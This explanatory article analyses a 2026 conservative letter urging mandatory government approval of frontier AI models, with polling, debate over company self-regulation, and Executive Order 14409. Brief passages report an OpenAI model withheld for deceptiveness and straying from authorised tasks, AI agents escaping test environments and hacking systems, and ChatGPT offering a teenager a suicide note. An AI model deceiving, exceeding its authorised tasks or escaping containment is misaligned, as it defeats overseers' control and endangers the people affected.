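Kremer and Steinhauser worry about many of the same things. The programme of Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI covers jobs, electricity, chatbots and chips, all of which appear in Kremer's April article. They differ more in their audiences. Kremer told Transformer that she would rather be "in a field with all my people at a rally" than at a reception with power brokers. The Alliance publishes a weekly brief for policymakers and their staff, and Steinhauser has written for the Washington Examiner, a conservative publication with many readers in politics.

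Axios called them both "conservative anti-AI activists". The label fits the tone of Kremer's article, which mentions no benefits of AI and presents the people who build it as enemies of her movement. The label fits her demands less well, because neither she nor the group calls for a halt to AI development.

The label "anti-AI" was misleading for Steinhauser in May 2026. The Alliance argued that good testing would "build the confidence necessary for AI adoption at scale", which an opponent of AI would be unlikely to want. The Decoder's term for the Alliance, "AI-critical", was more accurate. "Conservative" is accurate for Steinhauser but not for his organisation, which seeks support from both parties. The anti-AI label became easier to defend in November 2026, when the Alliance joined other nonprofits in suing several leading AI companies to freeze new models.

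## Who else signed, and do the signatories speak for Republican voters?

Just over 60 people signed the letter, more than half of them church leaders. Polls suggest that most Republican voters, like the signatories, want rules on AI. There is much less evidence that these voters want the federal government to approve each frontier model, or that the issue affects how they vote.

### Counting the signatories

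Axios counted "more than 60" allies of Trump, and WCBM counted Bannon "and 60 others". The Decoder used "MAGA-aligned groups" in its headline and called the signatories a coalition of organisations, but every signatory it named was a person.

The Decoder gave affiliations for the people it named, but that doesn't mean their employers endorsed the letter. For example, Geoffrey Miller's signature doesn't represent the University of New Mexico, where he is a psychologist. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 was clearer, because the Future of Life Institute listed the organisations that endorsed it under their own heading. These included the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. In May, news reports mentioned only that its employee Michael Toscano had signed. Humans First is the only organisation that clearly backed the May letter.

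WCBM put the number of church leaders at around three dozen. That leaves about 25 other signatories, including Bannon, Kremer, Steinhauser and four policy or political figures whom The Decoder named. Most of the rest were regional activists.

Axios, The Decoder and WCBM named no sitting member of Congress among the signatories, not even Josh Hawley or Marsha Blackburn, and nobody from large conservative institutions such as the Heritage Foundation. Reporters had good reason to mention a senator, so probably none signed. Kremer sits on the Republican National Committee, but most signatories seem to be people who don't have to vote on AI bills or answer to Trump for their votes.

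### The lesser-known policy figures

Jason Van Beek works for the Future of Life Institute. At the 2025 National Conservatism Conference, Miller attacked AI developers and Toscano questioned the race with China.

In November 2025 Toscano, a Catholic, signed a letter from faith leaders about preemption, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025). The other signatories included rabbis, a member of a Buddhist AI initiative and Mat Staver, the founder of the Christian legal group Liberty Counsel.

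Ryan Girdusky is from the 1776 Project PAC, which backs conservative candidates for school boards. He is better known for school politics than for anything he has said about AI, so his signature suggests the worry had spread beyond people who work on the subject. Van Beek and Steinhauser are both employed to campaign for AI safety, so their signatures are weaker evidence of this.

### Why did so many pastors sign?

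Protestant ministers had written to Trump about AI a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* lists the letter's signatories, including Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders, Samuel Rodriguez of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and Doug Clay, who leads the Assemblies of God. The ministers published the letter on 21 May 2025, according to Business Report (2025), and warned of "potential peril".

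The ministers' 2025 letter was much gentler than the one from Humans First. It told Trump that he was the world's leader "by Divine Providence", according to Time's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. Fox News reported that the ministers wanted to see AI "accelerating responsibly" rather than slowing down. They also cited warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman that AI would take jobs in most industries. The 2026 letter kept the praise for Trump but asked him to require testing and approval. It is unclear from news reports whether any of the 2025 ministers signed it too.

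Days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told cardinals that he had taken his name from Leo XIII, who addressed the upheavals of the industrial revolution, and that the Church now faced "another industrial revolution". The Protestant ministers cited him less than two weeks later. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* quotes Toscano as saying that Leo "made it quite clear" the Church should speak about how people use AI as well as what it is.

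Pastors also see some of the effects firsthand. The same article describes Michael Grayston, the Austin pastor who works with Steinhauser's Alliance, leading a discussion about teenagers who turn to AI companions. Others object on the religious grounds that Joe Allen and Bannon had raised on *War Room*. In the Fortune article *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) writes that many religious Christians view AI as a "false god".

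Security tests would settle neither worry, but the pastors may simply have agreed that somebody should be able to tell AI companies no.

Pastors are also useful to a campaign. Daniel Schiff, the Purdue policy scientist, told WCBM that a coalition able to "talk to church groups" could push back locally as well as nationally. AI safety groups have noticed this, and the Future of Life Institute hosts the 2025 ministers' letter on its website. This doesn't make the pastors' views less sincere. But the pastors didn't poll their congregations before signing, so their three dozen signatures are weak evidence of what churchgoing Republicans think.

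### How worried are Republicans?

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that polling "shows the American people are with us". She is right about general unease over AI. In 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by Transformer. Pew added in the heading of its article, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, that the parties' views on regulation differ.

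The gap between Republicans and Democrats is wider when a poll measures how strongly people feel. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, conducted between 19 and 23 March, in which 78% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats were very or somewhat concerned about AI. But only 28% of Republicans were *very* concerned, compared with 49% of Democrats.

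Republicans are also more satisfied than Democrats with what the government has done to regulate AI. In *AI Topline* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 53% of Republicans said it had done too little and 39% said it had done about the right amount. Among Democrats the figures were 77% and 14%. The survey covered 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March. Trump was president then and favoured light regulation, so some Republicans may have answered out of loyalty to him more than support for his AI policy.

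In a March poll by Vanderbilt University, 61% of Republicans favoured regulating AI, compared with 56% of Democrats, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). The result probably differs from Annenberg's because the two polls asked different questions. A Republican can favour regulation in principle and still think the country already has enough of it.

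Wording also affects the totals for all voters. Kremer had cited Quinnipiac's finding that 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough. In Annenberg's poll, 65% said it had done too little. In an early June poll of 2,585 people, reported by The Center Square, only 45% of registered voters said there was "too little" regulation. Nearly a fifth of that poll's voters chose none of the three answers (too little, too much or about right), compared with 1% in Annenberg's. Many people seem to have no firm view until a pollster pushes them to choose.

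Fox News polled 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May, between the day Humans First sent the letter and the day it became public. Among Republicans, 77% said that AI rules should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). This helps the signatories less than it appears to, because an opponent of vetting could say that beating China *is* the public interest. Slightly more voters also assigned a great deal of responsibility for the issue to the tech industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%).

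### Do Republicans want testing or approval?

Only a few polls asked about anything close to the letter's request, and organisations with a position on AI safety paid for the most relevant ones.

*National Tracking Poll* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), surveyed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May, a week before the letter. The day after the poll ended, ARI wrote to Trump to commend his reported plan to screen frontier models. The Future of Life Institute, which employs Van Beek, released its own poll of Republican voters on 22 May, the day after Trump called off the signing of an order on voluntary testing. Kahn reports the results of the institute's poll without the sample size or the exact questions. In March, the institute had launched an advertising campaign about AI costing up to $8 million (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

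Kremer has cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a research group that studies public opinion on AI. The poll, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), recruited 1,007 likely voters through opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June. About 339 were Republicans. The stated margin of error is 4.2 points for the full sample, but the margin for Republicans alone would be about seven.

| Poll | What respondents favoured | Republicans |
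|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory guardrails over no regulation | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute | Required government review before release over voluntary review | 62% |
| ARI | Independent security testing required by law, over voluntary testing or none | 71% |
| Future of Life Institute, reported by Kahn | Government testing of models before release | 79% |
| ARI | Power to delay a model that experts have found to be a serious threat | 81% |
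| Future of Life Institute, reported by Kahn | Power to block models that threaten national security | 87% |
| ARI | Government approval before release, over a drug-style safety review or neither | 41% |

The 77% that Kremer cites is the least informative number in the table. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. Respondents could choose "no regulation", with users bearing all responsibility for illegal activity, or guardrails to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from escaping human control. Few people would pick the first. When the institute offered a temporary ban on more powerful AI as the alternative to no regulation, 56% of Republicans chose the ban. When the alternative to the ban was guardrails, only 18% did. Respondents were rejecting the least attractive option, so their choice doesn't show support for a detailed policy.

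The 62% for required review is better evidence. It shows that most Republicans would go further than the voluntary system Trump set up eight days before the poll. But the question was only about requiring companies to submit their models for review, not about letting officials refuse them, so it measures support for mandatory testing rather than for a system of government approval.

More Republicans would let the government block a model than would have it test one, but the questions about delaying and blocking assumed that the model was dangerous. It is easy to agree that someone should stop a dangerous product. An approval system's hard decisions are about models whose danger is uncertain.

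ARI came closest to asking about the letter's demand. Its respondents could say that the government "must approve" AI systems as safe before release, that it should require a review like the Food and Drug Administration's for new medicines, or neither. Half chose the drug-style review, 41% chose approval and 9% chose neither. A drug company can't sell a new medicine without the agency's approval, so many who chose the review may have wanted approval too. On that reading, about nine in ten Republicans agree with Bannon. But ARI called the systems "risky" at the start of the question, offered no "not sure" answer and mentioned no costs, so true support could be a good deal lower.

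The AI Policy Institute included objections in some of its questions. When it told respondents that a formal review could create red tape, slow innovation and give officials too much control, 66% of Republicans still supported a review. That is encouraging for the signatories, though one sentence of criticism in a survey is much less persuasive than months of industry advertising.

Republican voters and the signatories do seem to agree that AI companies should not police themselves. ARI found that 82% of Republicans thought "Big Tech companies developing powerful AI systems should not be allowed to police themselves", which is almost the letter's wording. Dean Ball, lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, conceded in Politico's *Poll* (2026) that Republican voters generally don't accept that no regulation is best.

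### Would the issue change their votes?

In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 81% of Republicans approved of Trump's job performance. Since 77% also wanted guardrails, at least 58% must have held both views. Most Republicans who disagree with a hands-off policy on AI have evidently not withdrawn their approval of Trump over it.

In the same poll, 69% of Republicans expected AI to become a more important political issue, but a person can expect that without caring much about AI. Pollsters could better measure how much Republicans care by asking them to rank AI against immigration or prices, or by asking whether they would abandon a candidate who opposed vetting.

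Many voters also doubt the federal government, which the signatories want to put in charge. A Fox News poll on AI and work found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that had barely changed since 2023. Voters with these doubts could still want models tested.

Republicans may be more likely to lose votes over data centres, because these facilities affect particular places. Megan Mullin, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told AFP (carried by The Standard) that they often go up in rural areas where people already feel ignored by politicians. Trump won 69% of the rural vote in 2024. Mullin saw "some simmering roots of an AI backlash" there, but not yet a strong one.

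## Why do the signatories distrust AI companies to police themselves?

Kremer, Bannon and their allies think AI companies won't restrain themselves. They cite past censorship, the pursuit of profit, political spending, harm to children, the companies' own warnings and the public's lack of any say. These reasons vary a good deal in quality, and some count against the government as much as against the companies.

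### Did the AI companies silence conservatives?

When Humans First relaunched in April 2026, Kremer said that the billionaires who removed Trump from social media had also "silenced anyone who questioned the COVID narrative", according to the Washington Examiner. She implied that they had abused their power and should not be given more.

Facebook, Twitter and YouTube did suspend Trump's accounts in January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, and all three took down posts that contradicted official advice on Covid-19. But most of the leading frontier AI companies played no part in this. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. Of these, only Google, which owns YouTube, had suspended Trump. OpenAI had no social network in 2021,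 and Anthropic was just starting up. Meta, which owns Facebook, also develops advanced models. So does Elon Musk's xAI, but Musk bought Twitter after the suspensions and restored Trump's account.

Google and Meta have since changed course. The law professor Jonathan Turley wrote in *Unacceptable and Wrong* (2025) that Google had condemned the Biden administration's pressure on it over Covid posts, and that Meta had copied Musk's looser rules. Kremer could reply that a company that changes its rules to suit whoever is in power is not a reliable guardian.

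Google's admission also raises a problem for the letter's proposal. Biden's officials pressured Google when they had no formal power over its products. They could have put much more pressure on a company that needed their permission to release its next model.

### Do the companies put profit before country?

Kremer complains that AI billionaires warn about China while lobbying to sell it chips, but names no company and cites no evidence of the lobbying. The complaint best fits Nvidia, which earns its money mainly from chips, whereas a rule on releasing frontier models would mostly bind other firms.

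Greed isn't the only possible motive, either. Frank Francone, a California lawyer who writes about AI, argues in The Fulcrum that America keeps its technological edge by expanding, not shrinking, the commercial base that supports it. On this view, a chipmaker that sells more abroad can spend more on its next generation of chips. He may be wrong, but someone could believe this without wanting to help China.

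He also notes that Trump had begun to loosen the limits on exports. Companies need the government's permission to sell the most advanced chips to China, so the industry doesn't police itself here. It lobbied the government, which relaxed the rules. The same thing could happen to an approval system for AI models. Gold reported that Humans First did at least call for export controls in the platform it published in October.

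### Leading the Future and its $140 million

Kremer warned in The Washington Times that AI billionaires had pledged hundreds of millions of dollars to use against politicians who backed "any guardrails". Her best evidence is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025 and has raised more than $140 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

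*OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the group hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary, which she lost. Spending like this can influence politicians the group never attacks, because they can see what happened to others.

By 26 October 2026 Leading the Future had spent $27.4 million on primaries and $7.4 million on the general election, a total of about a quarter of what it had raised. This included $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the New York Democrat in whose district Humans First held its March meeting. Bores had sponsored his state's AI transparency law, which requires developers to publish their safety plans but does not let anyone block a model. In his case, "any guardrails" is only a slight exaggeration. Most of the group's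 other spending supported candidates, in both parties.

Leading the Future says it opposes policies that stifle innovation or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its best-known donors are investors and executives rather than the frontier companies. Supporters of regulation also spend money on politics. Two former members of Congress founded a rival network, Public First, and in July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build conservative support for AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

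Still, the industry's record makes it harder to believe that the companies object only to badly written rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz both supported the failed 2025 ban on state AI laws, when there were no federal rules to replace them.

Kremer told Transformer that the industry had "built a moat around the White House". If she is right, she is asking the industry's friends to approve its products. Her answer is that grassroots pressure can overcome money and that Trump "can be moved on issues". Such pressure might be enough to get an order signed. It would be harder to keep a testing office honest for years afterwards, because its decisions would get attention from every AI company but few voters.

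### Adam Raine and harm to children

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, the same day that technology companies and investors announced $200 million for two super PACs, including Leading the Future. Woolf reports that Adam's father told senators ChatGPT had offered to write his son's suicide note. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

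Both accounts could be largely true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline dozens of times and still say something terrible in a later message.

The argument about self-policing depends more on what OpenAI knew than on whether ChatGPT caused the death, because a company can test its product carefully and still miss a danger. The signatories' case would be much stronger if OpenAI expected such conversations and released the product anyway, or learned about them afterwards and did too little. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents about what it knew.

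The case also shows that pre-release tests would have to vary widely. A tester can check in an afternoon whether a model will explain how to culture a dangerous virus. Testers would have to pose as a distressed teenager for weeks of conversation to find a danger like the one the Raines describe, and even then they might miss what happens to one user among hundreds of millions. So the government would also need to monitor products after release.

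More cases followed on 14 October 2026, when eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones. But Trump carried all eight states in 2024, and their officials sued without waiting for a new federal agency.

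### Why do companies build what they warn about?

Kremer treats the industry's own warnings as a reason to doubt that executives can judge their own work well. If they believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, they are knowingly exposing other people to that risk, and if they don't, they are misleading the public, perhaps to make their products sound more powerful.

Defenders of the AI companies say executives may think that somebody will build these systems whatever they do, and that it is safer if a careful company builds them first. But this argument holds only if the company can stay careful while it competes. Thomas (2026) reports in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for its new models. The company said it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

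That is stronger evidence for the signatories' position than anything about censorship or chips, because it applies even if no one is greedy or dishonest. A company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that binds both companies removes much of the pressure to avoid such delays.

Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, has since asked for such a rule, so it wants much of what Bannon wants. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal for testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, but the evaluator in that plan could not block anything.

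### Who gave the companies the right to decide?

The letter's complaint about "unelected elites" would apply even if every AI company behaved perfectly. According to an opinion article carried by ArcaMax, twelve frontier companies published their own safety frameworks in 2025 "without public input or democratic mandate". In doing so, they decided how much danger to other people was acceptable.

Airlines and drug companies are also unelected, but they take risks within limits that elected governments set. An opponent of the letter could say that voters have already made their choice on AI. Trump campaigned on a promise to repeal Biden's AI order, and he did, so an elected president decided to leave more to the companies. This argument is especially strong against people who supported him.

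The signatories can answer that very few people voted for Trump because of his AI policy, and that most Republicans tell pollsters they want required reviews. But if their complaint is about democratic consent, they would do better to take it to Congress than to the White House, because Congress can debate a law in public and the next president can't revoke that law alone.

### Did the companies restrain themselves in 2026?

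OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. No federal law required it to do so. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

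Anthropic's limited release of Mythos that spring is another example. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations used Mythos to find and fix their own security flaws. An article from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, holds this up as the model for AI safety and argues that Washington "simply cannot move fast enough" to do the same.

Anthropic was stricter than the government on one issue. Its talks with the Pentagon broke down partly because officials would not rule out using its products for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Gizmodo. Conservatives who fear mass surveillance might prefer the company's judgment to the government's on that issue.

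These are real examples of restraint, but OpenAI wrote the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, could have weakened it, and ran the tests itself. Outsiders know that it held this model back, but they don't know how many others, if any, it released despite similar doubts.

Some former employees of AI companies now criticize them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (2026) covers his resignation, but it is a newsletter from CAIS, which is not neutral on the subject. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down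 when necessary. Two resignations are weak evidence about companies with thousands of employees, but Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of how OpenAI reports on safety.

More worryingly, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters report on possible European investigations. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reportedly had to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI model that summer. Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies then announced a voluntary safety alliance. *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, a statement from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, said the incident should end the "illusion" that such initiatives were enough.

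The companies deserve some credit for disclosing the escapes. An agent that breaks out of a test environment does its damage before release, so a government check just before release would come too late. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the administration on 30 July asking for an investigation of the Hugging Face incident with independent auditors, and for rules on what companies must disclose about their internal capabilities, testing and incidents. Those rules would apply to work inside the laboratory, which the May letter may not have covered.

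### Does distrust lead to government approval?

Someone can distrust AI companies and still reject the letter's remedy. *Here's What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (Bolt, 2026) suggests holding the companies accountable through existing tort law, which lets people sue for damages when they are harmed. This approach needs no new agency, and no official decides in advance what the public may use. Like the liability rules that Steinhauser's Alliance wants, it would do more to address cases like the Raines' than to address a catastrophe.

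California, New York and Illinois address secrecy by making developers publish a safety framework and explain how they handle catastrophic risks. But this leaves the companies "grading their own homework", according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed that developers of the most advanced systems report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Moran and Lieu also want companies to keep the technical ability to shut down a dangerous model.

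The Washington Examiner article argues for outside audits, which it compares to crash tests for cars. CAISI and other experts would decide how much risk was acceptable, and independent bodies would test the products. Thomas would instead let the industry write binding rules through a body under government oversight, as the financial industry does.

Under either arrangement the government could hire fewer engineers, but someone would have to choose the auditors. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access employees have. The conservative blogger Lisa Carr dismissed METR's staff as Amodei's friends, in a post that Welborn (2026) republished as *Woke Elitists Won't Save Us From AI*. Carr has a point about the choice of evaluators, since Anthropic would be one of the companies they evaluated.

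None of these remedies stops a company that knows a model is dangerous from paying the damages, publishing the audit and releasing it anyway. Only a power to refuse approval would, so the case for government approval depends on how likely companies are to do this. Anthropic's abandoned guarantee suggests that competition could push them towards it, although OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that they can still resist.

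### Would approval become censorship?

The conservative journalist Mollie Hemingway said that people promoting fear of AI want control "for a post-Trump environment" so that they can censor opponents and shut out competitors (quoted in LaChance 2026, *Mollie Hemingway*).

It is reasonable to worry about what a future president would do with the power to approve models, and Republicans have given liberals grounds for the same worry. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes Republican pressure on AI companies over their chatbots' politics. The Center for American Progress notes that Trump has issued an order against "woke AI". An official who wanted a chatbot to be kinder to the president could delay approving its next version, without having to forbid criticism.

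A law could reduce this danger by listing the hazards that officials may consider, such as bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, and excluding political content. It could also require officials to give written reasons and let companies appeal to a court. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure and judicial review of any government restriction on a model, and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule it. These safeguards would make abuse by officials easier to expose, though a determined administration could still find pretexts.

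Going without an approval system doesn't guarantee freedom from government control, either. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) described the government's review as "voluntary" but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Officials gained much of the power Hemingway fears, without the published criteria and appeals that a good law would contain.

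### Would it protect big companies or help China?

Hemingway also complains about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Anthropic's support for aviation-style testing makes this suspicion plausible. But the large companies disagree with one another. OpenAI's plan included no power to block a release, and Leading the Future's donors have spent millions fighting regulation. If licensing only benefited the biggest firms, more of them would be asking for it.

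Supporters of regulation also want to constrain some competitors. Riki Parikh (2026), the policy director of Steinhauser's Alliance, quoted an AI policy advocate who said that requirements under discussion in Congress could restrain "less responsible companies". That is a benefit if officials can tell careless companies from those that are just small. Limiting the rules to frontier models would spare most small companies, and government-funded tests would help the rest.

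The objection about China depends mostly on the length of the delay. Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones, according to an article in Just Security. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June, and Axios reported on 8 July that the government had cleared a broad launch. America could wait 12 days without losing its lead, but it might lose it by waiting six months.

A short delay might even slow China slightly. Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones, and they need access to the American models to do it.

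### Why would conservatives trust a federal agency?

Former Tea Party organisers like Kremer and Steinhauser can ask Washington to approve AI models without much contradiction. Under an approval system, a company must still decide that its model is ready, and then an official must agree. Someone who trusts neither has good reason to require both approvals, since a dangerous model would have to pass two separate reviews.

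The same reasoning fails for censorship, because a second person with a veto makes it more likely that somebody will suppress a useful or politically inconvenient model. Conservatives will therefore tend to judge the letter by whether they fear a dangerous release more than a wrongful refusal.

The second signature also adds little if the official can't judge the model independently. An agency without enough testers would have to rely on the company's own results, so the company would still be policing itself, but with government approval.

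### Can the government do the testing?

Trump's administration had cut some of the staff it would need. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported plans to fire up to 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and infrastructure such as power grids, lost about a third of its workforce after the start of 2025. The article adds that the next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, although the agency's acting director also planned to hire more than 300 people.

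The staff CISA lost included members of its red teams, who attack computer systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. The agency was helping to build a classified system for deciding which AI models need government scrutiny, according to Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, warned that a purge of the National Security Agency's leadership could make the new testing harder to coordinate. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) said in its headline that the cuts had "gutted" the government's security teams.

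"Gutted" describes CISA better than CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI is small but has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. It lacks money and influence more than talent. The White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it disliked his former employer, Anthropic. CyberScoop reported that his successor, Chris Fall, left within months.

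In June, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Publication matters for the signatories' purposes because outsiders who can't read the test results have to trust officials as well as the companies.

The government is short of staff, and AI companies have taken over some of its defensive work through programmes like Glasswing. An opinion article in CyberScoop welcomes this but warns that companies want to limit their liability and protect their reputations, which is not the same as protecting the country.

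A fairly small amount of money could fix part of the problem. CAISI has about $15 million this year. Britain's equivalent has almost six times as much and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. The British body found several of the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic listed in the safety documents for their latest models, while CAISI received credit for none. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The bill that a House committee considered in June would give it $20 million.

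## What did the White House do next, and what did the signatories do?

On 21 May, three days after Axios published the letter, Trump cancelled the signing of an order much milder than the one Bannon and Kremer had requested. He signed a revised version on 2 June. The revised order left testing voluntary and gave officials no power to approve or refuse a model. Humans First welcomed the order but asked for more, then spent much of the summer and autumn campaigning against data centres.

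### The cancelled signing

Under the May draft, AI companies could choose to submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the wording, according to Kahn, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony when Trump postponed it indefinitely. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

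Kahn attributes the reversal to a last-minute campaign by David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March. Sacks reportedly phoned Trump that Thursday, as did Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models. Earlier in the week, Sacks had attended briefings on the order and reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. Politico reported that he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would amount to a licensing regime in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

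Sacks was probably right about the second point. A government that already has tests, trained staff and a threshold can require companies to take part much more easily than one starting from nothing. Sacks feared such a requirement, but the signatories had good reason to hope for it.

Administration officials also disagreed with each other. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, had suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's, which is close to what Bannon wanted. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, responded on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were competing to run the tests.

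The White House already had an informal veto over Mythos. It reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to the model, but did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Britain's AI Security Institute had found almost as capable.

### How does Executive Order 14409 compare with the letter?

Trump signed the revised order privately, according to Taft. PBS reported that it wasn't immediately clear how much it differed from the version he had rejected, but the government's review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

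| | The letter | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies submit models? | Yes | No |
| Does a release need government approval? | Yes | No |
| Which dangers count? | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, and threats to infrastructure, finance, elections and defence | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| When does the review happen? | Before deployment, with no set number of days | For up to 30 days before the company shares the model with other "trusted partners" |
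| Who decides? | The government, with no agency named | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the company decides whether to take part and whether to release |

The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, would then decide whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, and the order doesn't mention CAISI, the department's testing centre. The intelligence agencies seem to have won most of the argument over who would be in charge. They know more than CAISI about advanced hacking, but outsiders can't check a classified threshold.

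The order's narrow scope matters as much as its voluntary form. The review would not cover a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking. Bioweapons were the first example the signatories gave of what frontier models might help people do.

The order goes beyond testing on cyberattacks, though. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, and to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. It also prioritises prosecuting people who hack with AI. Better defences protect a hospital from attacks that use Chinese models or models already on the market, which vetting new American models would not prevent.

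The order counts the 30 days from when a company plans to share the model with selected partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure. Some news reports instead described the 30 days as a period before public release, which could come later. If the partners got the model first, the public might wait longer than 30 days. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a company could offer the government a week.

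One clause of the order is almost a direct refusal of the signatories' request. Under it, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause limits only that section, not any powers officials have under other laws.

### Why did both sides praise the order?

Humans First praised the order but warned against relying on "Big Tech extremists to voluntarily do what is right", according to *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*, an AFP report in The Standard. Kremer told AFP that a ham sandwich on a New York street corner faced more regulation than AI. She did not blame Trump, and said his "heart and soul" was with the American people. On his podcast that day, Bannon talked about public anger over AI, which he said "may be the number one issue" outside Washington.

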